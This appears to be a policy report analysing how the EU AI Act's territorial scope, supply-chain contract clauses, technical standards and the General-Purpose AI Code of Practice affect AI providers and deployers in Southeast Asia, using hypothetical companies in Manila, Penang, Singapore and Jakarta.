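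Placing a system on the market includes supplying it for free. The law firm Freshfields, summarising Commission guidelines, reports that any means of supply counts, including online access, downloads and AI inside a physical product. The Singapore integrator therefore becomes a provider under Article 2(1)(a) once it gives a single bank in Frankfurt a login to the loan tool. A German integrator that builds a tool only for the bank in Jakarta falls outside that provision because it has put nothing on the EU market, and Article 2 does not list exports separately.

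The output rule is unusual because it can apply to AI that never enters the EU market. *Recital 22* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act, describes an EU company that contracts out work to a company abroad. The company abroad receives data from the EU, processes it with a high-risk AI system, and sends back the result. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies from using such arrangements to avoid the Act.

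The recital covers output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output is used there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls the difference slight but material. On the article's wording, a provider in Singapore could be liable because a customer forwarded a result to Europe without telling the provider. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, argues that this would be disproportionate, and that a provider should escape liability if it took all reasonable steps to keep its output out of the EU, such as putting warnings in the system. Bartylla adds that the output rule applies to AI systems and not to general-purpose models. If a US developer kept a model out of Europe entirely, a Manila firm's use of it for a German client would not subject the developer to the duties for general-purpose models.

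The definition of a provider causes a further problem. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a provider is someone who develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service. The most natural reading ties both acts to the EU. A company that had kept its system out of the EU would then not be a provider, and Article 2(1)(c) could never apply to it as a provider. A court would probably reject that reading, since Recital 22 is specifically about such systems. Deployers don't have this problem, because their definition doesn't mention the EU.

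The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) come closest to an official answer on foreign output. For providers whose systems are not on the EU market, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough to trigger the duties. Foreign deployers have duties if they foresee that the output will spread in the EU. The guidelines are not binding and cover only the transparency duties, so they leave out hiring and credit. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a study of African companies, found no detailed test of "used" in the Act and little official guidance on dashboards shared within multinational groups or results that pass through human reviewers.

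Article 2 also makes exclusions, mainly for AI with solely military, defence or national security purposes, systems built only for scientific research, testing before release (except in real-world conditions), and individuals' private use. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties, so a company cannot avoid the credit-scoring rules by publishing its code.

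### A phone from Vietnam and a medical device from Malaysia

Goods are the easiest cases. If a Vietnamese company sells phones in Poland with its own AI assistant, Articles 2(1)(a) and 2(1)(e) both apply to it. If the assistant carries another company's name, that company is the provider instead. A factory in Vietnam that only assembles phones for a foreign brand is not a provider either.

The phone maker's duties would be light. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an assistant or a battery optimiser is very unlikely to make the phone high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI is not a safety component just because it is inside a regulated product. The transparency duties still apply, but standard editing is exempt from marking. A camera app therefore does not have to mark a photo it has sharpened, though it probably has to mark one to which it has added a person.

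A Malaysian company that sells a medical device in the EU under its own name falls under the same provisions, with much heavier consequences. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, among regulated products, the high-risk rules cover only those that need an outside assessment under EU law. Software that reads X-rays would usually be high-risk, and so would AI that triggers a ventilator's alarm, but not AI that only schedules the ventilator's cleaning. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties it will waive for such products, so the company may not know its final duties until a year before they start.

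If a German manufacturer instead commissions the software from the Malaysian company and sells it under its own name, the German manufacturer is the provider, because the definition includes anyone who has a system developed and markets it as their own. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement under which the Malaysian supplier would owe the manufacturer information and technical help.

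### Job applicants in Manila

If a recruitment firm in Manila uses an AI tool to sift CVs for a manufacturer in Stuttgart and sends back a ranked shortlist, the AI Act applies to the firm under Article 2(1)(c) because someone in Germany uses the ranking. The case closely resembles the example in Recital 22. Okoro and Radeljić say the rule may also cover a similar case, in which a ranking is made in Johannesburg for an EU employer.

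Sifting CVs is a high-risk use. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's view is that human involvement does not change that classification. If the firm bought the tool, it is a deployer, and it would also take on the provider's duties if it put its own brand on the tool. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, but the bans already apply. The firm could not, for example, use AI to analyse the moods of the client's staff in recorded calls and report them to Stuttgart.

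The client may have fewer duties than the firm. In its transparency guidelines, the European Commission says that a company that commissions an advertising agency, with no say in how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a Stuttgart manufacturer that lets the Manila firm decide how to do the work might not be a deployer either. The Manila firm would then be the only deployer, and without the output rule the Act would not apply to any deployer.

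The firm could try to avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe companies that run their AI outside the EU and give its output to a human there, who makes the decision that reaches Europe. The company can then argue that the EU received a human judgement and no AI output. A recruiter in Manila who read the scores and typed up a shortlist would fit this description. Yew and colleagues present this as a way to comply with the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. They cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to try it.

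Okoro and Radeljić think that output may still count as used if it informs or supports a decision. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by passing the output through one employee with a spreadsheet. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Now suppose the Stuttgart client wants the shortlist for a plant in Cebu, and all the applicants are Filipinos living in the Philippines. The client still uses the output in Germany, so the case fits the wording of Article 2(1)(c). Bartylla tests outsourced work by asking whether giving the client the tool itself would have placed the tool on the EU market, and here it would have. The argument against applying the Act is that Recital 22 is meant to protect people in the EU, and these applicants are not there. The text leaves unclear which consideration should prevail.

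### Customers who travel

A customer of a Singapore bank moves to Paris, keeps the account, and applies for a loan through the bank's app. An AI system scores the application in Singapore, and the bank has no branch in France. Article 2(1)(c) is again the relevant provision, and this case is the least certain.

Read literally, the Act treats the score as used in Singapore, where the bank makes its decision. If use depends instead on who bears the risk, the score is used in France, where the rejected applicant lives. Bartylla rejects that test for most cases and proposes borrowing the scope of whatever EU law already governs the activity. EU banking rules exclude relationships that only the customer initiated, and the GDPR covers companies that envisage offering services to people in the EU. Under this proposal, the Singapore bank stays outside the Act while it merely keeps an old customer,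 but falls under it if it starts advertising loans to Singaporeans in France.

That is a sensible result, but the bank should not rely on it too heavily. It has the customer's Paris address on file, so it would struggle to argue that the use of its score in France was unforeseeable. Article 2 also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", which seems to describe this customer. Bartylla answers that the European Parliament's original version of this entry covered only AI already on the EU market, and that nothing suggests a change of policy. But the final text dropped that limit, and a court could apply the text as written.

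The AI Act doesn't apply when a German tourist in Thailand asks a Phuket hotel's chatbot about breakfast. Nobody uses the output in the EU, and the hotel has put nothing on the EU market.

The case is harder if the tourist chats from Hamburg before booking. Bartylla would place chatbot output wherever the affected person is, so on that view the Act would apply. The Commission's guidelines would exempt the chatbot's provider if the European use was only incidental, but that is difficult to argue for a hotel with a German booking page and prices in euros. The duty would usually fall on the company that made the chatbot, not the hotel.

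The hotel's advertising may be a bigger concern. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places as well as people, so an AI-made clip that passes for real footage of the hotel's beach can qualify. The Commission treats anyone who posts a deepfake on the open internet as foreseeing that people in the EU will see it. Taken literally, the Commission's reading means a hotel in Phuket would have to label such a clip even if it has never sought European guests. European authorities seem very unlikely to spend time on this.

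Article 2 does not mention citizenship, although news reports often describe the Act as covering any AI that affects EU citizens. An Indonesian student in Berlin has the same protection under the Act as a German neighbour, while a German tourist in Phuket has none there.

"Affects" is also too broad. Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that hosts services many Europeans depend on. A failure could harm people in the EU, but in Bartylla's analysis the system's output is used in Malaysia, where the servers are. The press version is too narrow in one respect, because the Act may cover the system that ranked the Cebu applicants, who are neither EU citizens nor in the EU.

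The bank in Jakarta falls under none of the entries because it lends to Indonesians in Indonesia, sells no AI, and uses the tool's output at home. Having a French expatriate among its applicants would not change this. Neither would buying the tool from a European vendor, as Okoro and Radeljić conclude about an African bank in that position. This could change if the bank began offering loans to Indonesian workers in the Netherlands.

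### Representatives, importers and distributors

Articles 22 and 54 of the Act require foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, so that someone within the EU's reach can answer for the product. The representative is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. It keeps the technical documents available, answers the authorities' questions, and must give up the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

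An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market an AI system bearing a non-EU company's name. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU. Freshfields notes that these two roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models.

Importers matter most for high-risk products. Before the Malaysian device goes on sale, its importer in Rotterdam will have to check that the manufacturer carried out the conformity assessment, prepared the documents, applied the CE mark and appointed a representative. If the importer has reason to doubt that the device complies, it must not put the device on the market. An ordinary phone assistant doesn't need these checks. The shortlist from Manila doesn't either, because it enters the EU only as an email.

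### Enforcing the Act without assets in the EU

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce most of the rules on AI systems, can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the consolidated law, the highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking a ban, and most other breaches, including those of the transparency rules, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A recruitment firm in Manila with €2 million in turnover would face at most €60,000 for breaking its duties as a deployer.

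A German authority can fine the firm, but it cannot seize assets in the Philippines to collect the money. Courts generally do not collect another state's public fines without a treaty, and the AI Act cannot oblige a Philippine court to help. The authority might be able to seize money that the Stuttgart client still owes the firm, since that debt is an asset in Germany. If the client has already paid every invoice, the authority has little means of collecting the fine.

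The EU can act more easily against products than against companies abroad. Under the Act, a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall retrieves it from deployers or takes it out of use. An authority can order the importer in Rotterdam to stop selling the Malaysian device, and the importer has premises, stock and a bank account in the Netherlands. Customs officers can also hold a shipment at the port. The manufacturer then loses its European sales, which probably worries it more than a fine that no one can collect.

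Services delivered online are harder to stop. An authority can try to have access blocked, but a small vendor can change its web address or send a shortlist as an attachment. The authority's most practical option is to put pressure on the European client, but it has less leverage if the client is not legally a deployer. Even where a foreign provider has no duties, the European Commission leaves open the possibility that authorities will treat the system's output as non-compliant, though it does not say what would follow.

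Enforcement is therefore strongest against physical goods and weakest against the outsourced work that lawmakers wrote the output rule to cover. A firm in Manila that wants to keep its German clients still has a good commercial reason to comply.

### How many deployments the Act covers

Article 2 probably covers only a small minority of AI deployments in Southeast Asia. Most banks, hospitals, shops and government offices in the region serve people who live there, and their AI has none of the links to the EU that would bring it under Article 2. The likely exceptions are exporters of goods that contain AI, software companies with European customers, and outsourcing firms that work for European clients. Even a company that is covered may have no duties, since the Commission's early estimate was that 85% of AI systems would have none.

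If one deployment in twenty had a link to the EU (an invented figure) and 15% of those carried duties, the Act would impose duties on fewer than one deployment in a hundred. That is probably too low, because outsourcing firms do a lot of work in sensitive areas such as hiring, and because the estimate that 85% carry no duties dates from before chatbots and image generators became common. If half of the linked deployments carried duties, the figure would be one in forty.

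Nobody can replace the invented figure with a real one yet. Companies rarely record where people use their systems' output, and vendors often don't know. In cases like the Paris customer, lawyers would disagree about whether to count the deployment even if they had all the facts. The EU database of high-risk systems will eventually show which Southeast Asian providers sell these systems in Europe, but registration for the listed sensitive uses is not compulsory until December 2027.

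A large share of AI tools in Southeast Asia may contain a base model whose developer has duties under the Act, but a far smaller share of the region's organisations have duties of their own.

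## Supply contracts, technical standards and company policies

Most companies in Southeast Asia have no duties under the AI Act, but some of them sell to companies that do. Suppose a Frankfurt company makes a credit-scoring tool for German banks, and the tool uses a software module from a firm in Penang, Malaysia, to read applicants' payslips and bank statements. The Frankfurt company is the provider of a high-risk system. The Penang firm only supplies a part, and Article 2 doesn't list suppliers of parts. Even if a regulator treated the module as a separate AI system, it would probably be in the lowest risk level because it only reads documents.

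### A clause from Frankfurt

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text with the July amendments, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* (the law firm's copy of the explanatory text) adds that suppliers include those that help with training, testing and software integration, so paragraph 4 can cover outsourced work as well as code.

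The Frankfurt company has more to lose than its supplier because *Article 99*, as adopted in 2024, sets the Act's 3% fines for breaches of the provider's duties but not of Article 25. If the module often mistakes a one-off bonus for regular salary, the tool will overrate some borrowers, and the Frankfurt company is responsible for the accuracy of the scores. It can't see how the Penang firm trained or tested the module, so it has to get that information by contract.

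A plausible clause would require the Penang firm to report error rates for each type of document, list the cases in which the module fails, and give 30 days' notice before changing it. Drafters can copy from the list that the Omnibus added to Article 25(2), which covers companies that turn someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one. The list requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where these are relevant.

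The Penang firm doesn't have to agree to every request. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that Article 25(4) covers a request only if the provider needs the information to meet a specific duty, and that a supplier should expect more questions the more its part affects the system's risks. On this reading, the Frankfurt company can ask for error rates, because a misread income changes the score directly. It would have a much weaker claim to the module's source code, which the firm can protect as a trade secret. For sensitive material in between, such as test procedures, Schnurr suggests a confidentiality agreement or a trusted third party that checks the material and vouches for it.

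The Commission has not adopted these proposals. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series. Large AI suppliers have an interest in a narrow reading.

The Penang firm has its own suppliers. It might buy labelled payslips from an outsourcing company in Cebu and rent a language model from a US developer, and the Frankfurt company has no contract with either. Schnurr recommends that each company pass the requirements up to its own suppliers in "back-to-back" contracts, but concedes that Article 25(4) barely addresses these links. The Frankfurt company's clause might reach the Cebu company as a requirement that a second person check one label in ten, and the manager who signs that contract may never have heard of the AI Act. The US developer, however, will probably offer the Penang firm only its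 standard terms.

A supplier could also refuse high-risk work. Under paragraph 2, the original provider of an ordinary system has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4 has no such exception, though Schnurr thinks that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms, provided that they don't market their product for it. Some small firms in Southeast Asia may find refusing cheaper than answering questions. EU law would then affect which firms supply European companies, but not how firms in Penang test software.

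If the firm signs, it could reuse its error tables at home. Suppose it also sells the module to the Singapore integrator that built the Jakarta bank's loan tool. It could easily send the integrator the tables, but the integrator has no right to them unless its own contract includes a similar clause. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, urges banks and hospitals in the region to write such contracts now, with advance notice of updates, deadlines for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspectors and a right to suspend use. Kashyap suggests borrowing the documentation template from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and also testing locally, because a good result on English-language data doesn't show that a model can read Indonesian loan files.

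A clause like this is weak evidence of EU influence when nobody knows why the parties included it. Kashyap describes a 2024 paper on good practices in which the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the city's bank regulator, advised banks to ask suppliers to tell them when an AI model changes. The authority can't fine a bank for ignoring the paper, but it can consider the bank's practice during inspections. A Singapore bank could therefore put the Frankfurt clause in its contracts, almost word for word, on the advice of its own regulator.

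Audit clauses are also hard to trace to a single EU law. Okoro and Radeljić point out that an EU bank's requests to a supplier may come from EU rules on outsourcing and digital resilience in finance as well as from the AI Act. If a fintech firm in Manila signed an audit clause with a German bank this year, the resilience rules are the more likely cause, because they already apply and the Act's high-risk duties do not.

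### Evidence from four African countries

Okoro and Radeljić's October 2026 study is about companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It separates four forms of exposure to the Act:

- **Legal applicability.** The Act binds the company by its own terms.
- **Contractual exposure.** A customer, vendor or parent company passes on requirements through an agreement, for example in warranties, audit clauses or duties to report incidents.
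- **Market-access exposure.** Evidence of good AI governance becomes a practical condition for winning or keeping EU business.
- **Supervisory or reputational exposure.** Regulators, investors or customers ask about a company's AI even though it is uncertain whether the Act applies.

The Penang firm risks losing market access even before it signs a contract, because the Frankfurt company can choose another supplier. Once it signs, it also risks liability for breaching the contract. Signing doesn't make it a provider under the Act, because a contract can allocate tasks and liability but can't change a company's legal role.

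The study covers four countries chosen for their contrasts and relies entirely on documents, such as laws, national strategies, company disclosures and news reports. It applies the same business scenarios to each country, including an African bank that buys from a European vendor and an African company in an EU supply chain. It draws on no interviews or confidential contracts, so its statement that European customers increasingly turn the Act's requirements into contract terms is an informed judgement rather than a count. It also treats the high-risk duties as having applied since August 2026, although the Omnibus had already postponed them, so it probably overstates the current pressure on suppliers. Some pressure remains, because a three-year contract signed today will still be running when the duties start in December 2027.

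Their findings are mostly about who has the evidence. A well-run bank may know little about its vendor's model, while a skilled fintech firm may have detailed test results but not know which legal role it has. Existing laws on privacy, outsourcing and cybersecurity help companies prepare, but don't determine whether the Act covers them or whether a system is high-risk. They also conclude that contracts may reach further than the law. They advise European customers not to demand "full AI Act compliance" from every supplier, and suppliers to negotiate such demands instead of accepting them as a statement of the law.

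The legal part of the study applies directly to Southeast Asia. A credit score for an EU lender raises the same questions under the Act whether a company produces it in Lagos or Manila. The commercial part applies less well. Egypt's outsourcing industry is a fair comparison for the Philippines', but the study concentrates on banks, fintechs and technology companies. In Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, many suppliers with European customers are factories, and those customers will mostly be preparing for the later date for AI in regulated products, August 2028.

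The paper also uses the GDPR as an analogy, one it calls informative but not decisive. The GDPR requires companies to put certain terms in their contracts with anyone who processes personal data for them, and the Commission has written standard clauses for sending data abroad. A payroll firm in Manila therefore sees much the same text from every European client. Article 25 of the AI Act lets the AI Office recommend model terms, but companies would be free to ignore them.

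### Standards

Without common terms, a supplier with ten European customers may have to fill in ten different questionnaires. A technical standard could replace them with one set of evidence.

The EU's own instrument is the harmonised standard, a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow one, but if they do, regulators presume that their system meets the requirements the standard covers, as the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. This presumption of conformity is much safer for a provider than having to argue its own interpretation of words like "appropriate".

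In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards. It expected the standards in 2025, but they were late. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start only after it had confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if some standards are unfinished. Until all the standards are finished, each European buyer has to decide for itself what to ask its suppliers for.

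International standards bodies have moved faster. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk processes and continual improvement. An outside auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers how the company organises its work and doesn't show that any particular product is safe. Because the Act's high-risk rules are about products and the harm they could do to people, CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give the Penang firm an orderly file to show the Frankfurt company, but neither company would gain a presumption of conformity from it.

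Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced the country's own framework, AI Verify, in 2022. It combines software tests with a checklist of documents and procedures, organised under eleven principles such as fairness, robustness and human oversight. A company tests its own system and gets a report, with no pass mark. AI Verify is not binding, and neither are Singapore's other AI governance instruments, which *AI Governance in Singapore* (2026), a brief from the Dutch government agency RVO, describes as soft law.

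The authority has also published mappings between AI Verify and other frameworks, in tables that pair each check in one framework with the matching item in the other. It made one in 2023 with NIST, the US standards agency, for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and another for ISO/IEC 42001. If the Jakarta bank's integrator has already recorded for AI Verify who can overrule the loan tool, it can reuse that record for an American customer that follows NIST's framework. The mappings have no legal effect under the EU AI Act.

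Greenleaf counts the adoption of EU ideas through standards as a Brussels effect, but the timing suggests that much of the content shared by EU rules and the standards has a common source. ISO and IEC set up their AI committee in 2017, with an American body as its secretariat, and the OECD published its AI principles in 2019. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until April 2021, and the Act's final definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. This fits Crum's view that governments watch and borrow from each other. If a Singapore company's records resemble those the Act requires, the records and the requirements may both come from the same committee papers.

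The EU can still influence a company's decision to adopt a standard that the EU didn't write. The Penang firm might pay for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only because a customer in Frankfurt wants to see one. European experts also sit on the ISO and IEC committee, and the Singapore authority designed AI Verify to be consistent with European as well as OECD principles. If the Penang firm started to follow prEN 18286 for all its customers, including those in Asia, that would be much better evidence of EU influence, because the standard exists to implement the Act.

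### Group policies and companies that cite the Act

A European parent company can instruct its subsidiaries directly, without a contract. For example, an insurance group in Munich might buy one hiring tool for all its offices and require a recruiter to review every rejection, including those in Kuala Lumpur. Applicants in Malaysia would then have a safeguard that EU law doesn't give them, though the group could withdraw it at any time.

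The policy may also be weaker in Kuala Lumpur than in Munich. Okoro and Radeljić note that a subsidiary may have to use a centrally chosen system without access to its technical file, the vendor contract or the history of changes. A recruiter who doesn't know what criteria the tool uses can still overrule it, but has less information on which to base that decision. The Act treats each company in the group separately, so a group-wide policy doesn't determine which of them is a provider or a deployer.

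Nobody has counted such policies in Southeast Asia. The nearest evidence is a dataset on what large companies disclose about AI, described in *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026). The researchers chose companies mainly by industry risk, market value and number of employees, and adjusted the sample to balance developed and emerging markets. A language model filled in a survey form for each company, using only what its public documents stated explicitly. People checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

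The original report covers 2,972 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari's July article for Euronews, describes a later analysis by the Foundation that covers 2,973. In both, 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the AI Act. The later analysis also found that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The numbers of companies in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

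| Group | Published share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | | 2,973 |
| With a formal AI framework | 13% of the sample | about 386 |
| Citing the AI Act | 53% of those with a framework | about 205 |
| Citing the Act, based outside the EU | 47% of those citing it | about 96 |
| Citing the Act, based in the US | 35% of the non-EU group | about 34 |
| Citing the Act, based in Asia | 28% of the non-EU group | about 27 |

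Because the published percentages are rounded, the non-EU group could be anywhere from about 91 to 102 companies. The Asian row depends on interpreting the "citation rate" of roughly 28% that Hajdari gives for Asian firms as a share of this non-EU group. That reading makes sense because North America's share of just under 40% and the 24% for non-EU European countries then leave 8% for everywhere else. The rate can't be a share of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample, because that would give about 358 companies, more than cite the Act worldwide.

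On that interpretation, about 2% of the Asian companies cite the Act. The original report divides its sample only by continent, and its Asian group includes Japan, China, South Korea and India, so the number of Southeast Asian companies citing the Act may be in single figures. Asian companies may also follow rules they don't write about. The report found that larger companies disclose more about AI governance, and half of its small companies (those worth under $2 billion) are in Asia.

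The Act is still the most popular framework by a wide margin. Among companies with a framework, 12% cited NIST's and 10% cited ISO/IEC standards. The survey form may have widened the margin. The report's examples of preset answers include the AI Act but neither NIST nor ISO/IEC, and a language model may be more likely to record an answer that is already on the form.

The Foundation describes the later result as evidence of a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based". Hajdari's article states that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company headquartered outside the EU can still be bound by it. Many of the American companies that cite the Act are technology and healthcare firms with large sales in the EU, and the Act binds those that sell AI there. Some of the 27 or so Asian companies are probably in the same position, since the analysis found them concentrated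 among technology firms in global supply chains. Companies that cite the Act with no legal reason to do so would be better evidence, but nobody has separated them from the others.

The sample has 676 companies in Europe outside the UK, so at least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with at most about 4% of companies based elsewhere. If companies cited the Act mainly to follow a respected global benchmark, the gap should be smaller.

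Companies can also cite the Act without changing their products. The report uses data from 2025, when no high-risk duties applied, so companies that cited the Act then were mostly describing their plans. In the whole sample, 12.4% of companies reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% reported a register of their AI models. Without some kind of inventory, a large company can hardly know which of its systems are high-risk. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an outside contributor's article in The Brussels Times, argues that the real test is whether the people affected can understand when a company is using AI and challenge harmful results.

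According to Hajdari, non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data, while EU companies did better on staff training. Technology firms make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and they tend to have such policies anyway. A company whose strategy and board committee both refer to the AI Act can still sell customers in Jakarta a version of its product without the features the Act requires in Europe.

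## One AI product for the world, or regional versions

A company that cites the AI Act in its policies still has to decide whether to release the same product in Southeast Asia as in the EU. The choice matters most for developers of base models, since thousands of applications in the region can run on one model. These developers mostly release the same model everywhere. Features, labels and launch dates differ by country far more often than models do, but rarely because of the AI Act.

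### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

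The European Commission's page for the Code lists 21 signatories, including Google, IBM and small firms such as the French start-up Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The list does not include Alibaba or DeepSeek, the Chinese developers whose free models are popular in Southeast Asia, or AI Singapore, the government-backed programme that makes models for the region's languages.

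Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company that stays off the list still has the duties, and that the AI Office can fine it just for refusing a request for information.

### What the Code changes outside Europe

Some of the Code's commitments affect how a company trains a model, so they reach every customer who uses it. Others require documents that only European officials read. The table sorts the main commitments into these two groups.

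| What signatories commit to | Where the effect falls |
|---|---|
| Obey websites' crawling instructions, respect paywalls, skip listed piracy sites | Training data, so the model everywhere |
| Prevent output that illegally copies training material | The model everywhere if done in training; possibly one region if done with a filter |
| Reduce dangerous behaviour, for example by cleaning training data or training the model to refuse | The model everywhere |
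| Reduce dangerous use, for example by filtering requests or limiting who gets access | The service, which can differ by country |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Everywhere, until the company publishes the weights |
| Write a safety framework, model reports and incident reports | The AI Office, with public summaries where they help to reduce risk |
| Document the model | The AI Office on request, and in part the firms that build on the model |

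The crawling rules are the clearest case of a commitment that can't be confined to Europe. Signatories promise that their crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web, will follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may not take. Crawlers read this file the same way wherever the website is based, so an Indonesian newspaper that shuts them out benefits too, and its articles will be missing from the model in every country.

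The Code may not have caused this, since OpenAI was already telling publishers in 2023 how to block its crawler with robots.txt. The promise covers only crawlers run by a signatory or on its behalf. If a signatory buys a dataset that someone else scraped, the promise doesn't apply, though EU copyright law still may.

The safety chapter has the same problem of timing. Signatories must assess a model's risks before placing it on the EU market, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such frameworks by the end of 2023. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 explanation of how its work fits the Code, which largely described things it already did. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet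 Yicai, lists testing before release, published "system cards" on each model's risks, a network of outside testers, and a public specification of how the models should behave. OpenAI doesn't do any of these only for Europe.

The Code may do more to preserve existing safeguards than to add new ones. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let them consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already done so. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence. If the Office holds to that and a company keeps a safeguard it would otherwise have dropped, its customers in Jakarta keep that safeguard too.

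The Code also makes a looser version for Asia harder to defend. It defines a model as all the versions that together make up the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. This makes sense because someone in Manila can use an unguarded version to attack a network in Munich. A signatory would struggle to call a model's risks acceptable in Europe while selling an unguarded version elsewhere.

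A signatory must tell the AI Office within five days if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days if it is involved in a death. A Manila hospital that runs the same model has no right to see either report.

### The documentation a developer in Singapore receives

The Singapore integrator that builds the Jakarta bank's loan tool wants to know what is in the tool's base model. The ticks on the Code's *Model Documentation Form* mark which kinds of reader each item is for, and so how much of the information goes to anyone besides the authorities.

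| Firms that build on the model receive | Only the authorities receive, on request |
|---|---|
| A short description of the architecture | The steps of the training process and the reasons for them |
| The kinds and maximum sizes of input and output | How the provider obtained and selected the data |
| Intended uses and suitable kinds of system | The languages and regions that the data cover |
| Required hardware and software | Steps taken to find bias in the data |
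| The types of training data, their general sources, and how the provider cleaned them | Measures to detect illegal content and unlawfully used personal data |
| The model's size, as a range | The exact size, and the computing power and energy used in training |

The right-hand column lists most of what the integrator needs. How well a loan tool reads Indonesian documents depends on how much Indonesian was in the model's training data, and a lender should care about bias. An integrator in Frankfurt doesn't receive this information automatically either.

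Signatories must answer further questions from "downstream providers" within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if those firms need the information to understand the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. A Singapore integrator with one bank in Frankfurt among its customers can ask such questions and, subject to any confidentiality terms, use the answers in its Jakarta tool. An integrator that sells only in Indonesia probably isn't a downstream provider under the Act, so it has to rely on the supplier's goodwill or its own contract.

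Providers may voluntarily share the documentation in the left-hand column, since it already exists. But the Code only encourages signatories to publish it. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has criticised the Code for this and wants public reporting. The only document that everyone can read, including developers in Jakarta, is the summary of training content, which the Act requires providers to publish.

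### Release dates

Release dates also show whether a company sells one version everywhere. The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge why a release was late or never came.

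| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to a model while it ranked as the most capable | 71 days, web app only | None |

Ordinary users in the EU waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, in the app. European developers could build on it through its programming interface as soon as American developers could. Anthropic launched the app's new models in 159 countries in March 2024, including Singapore.

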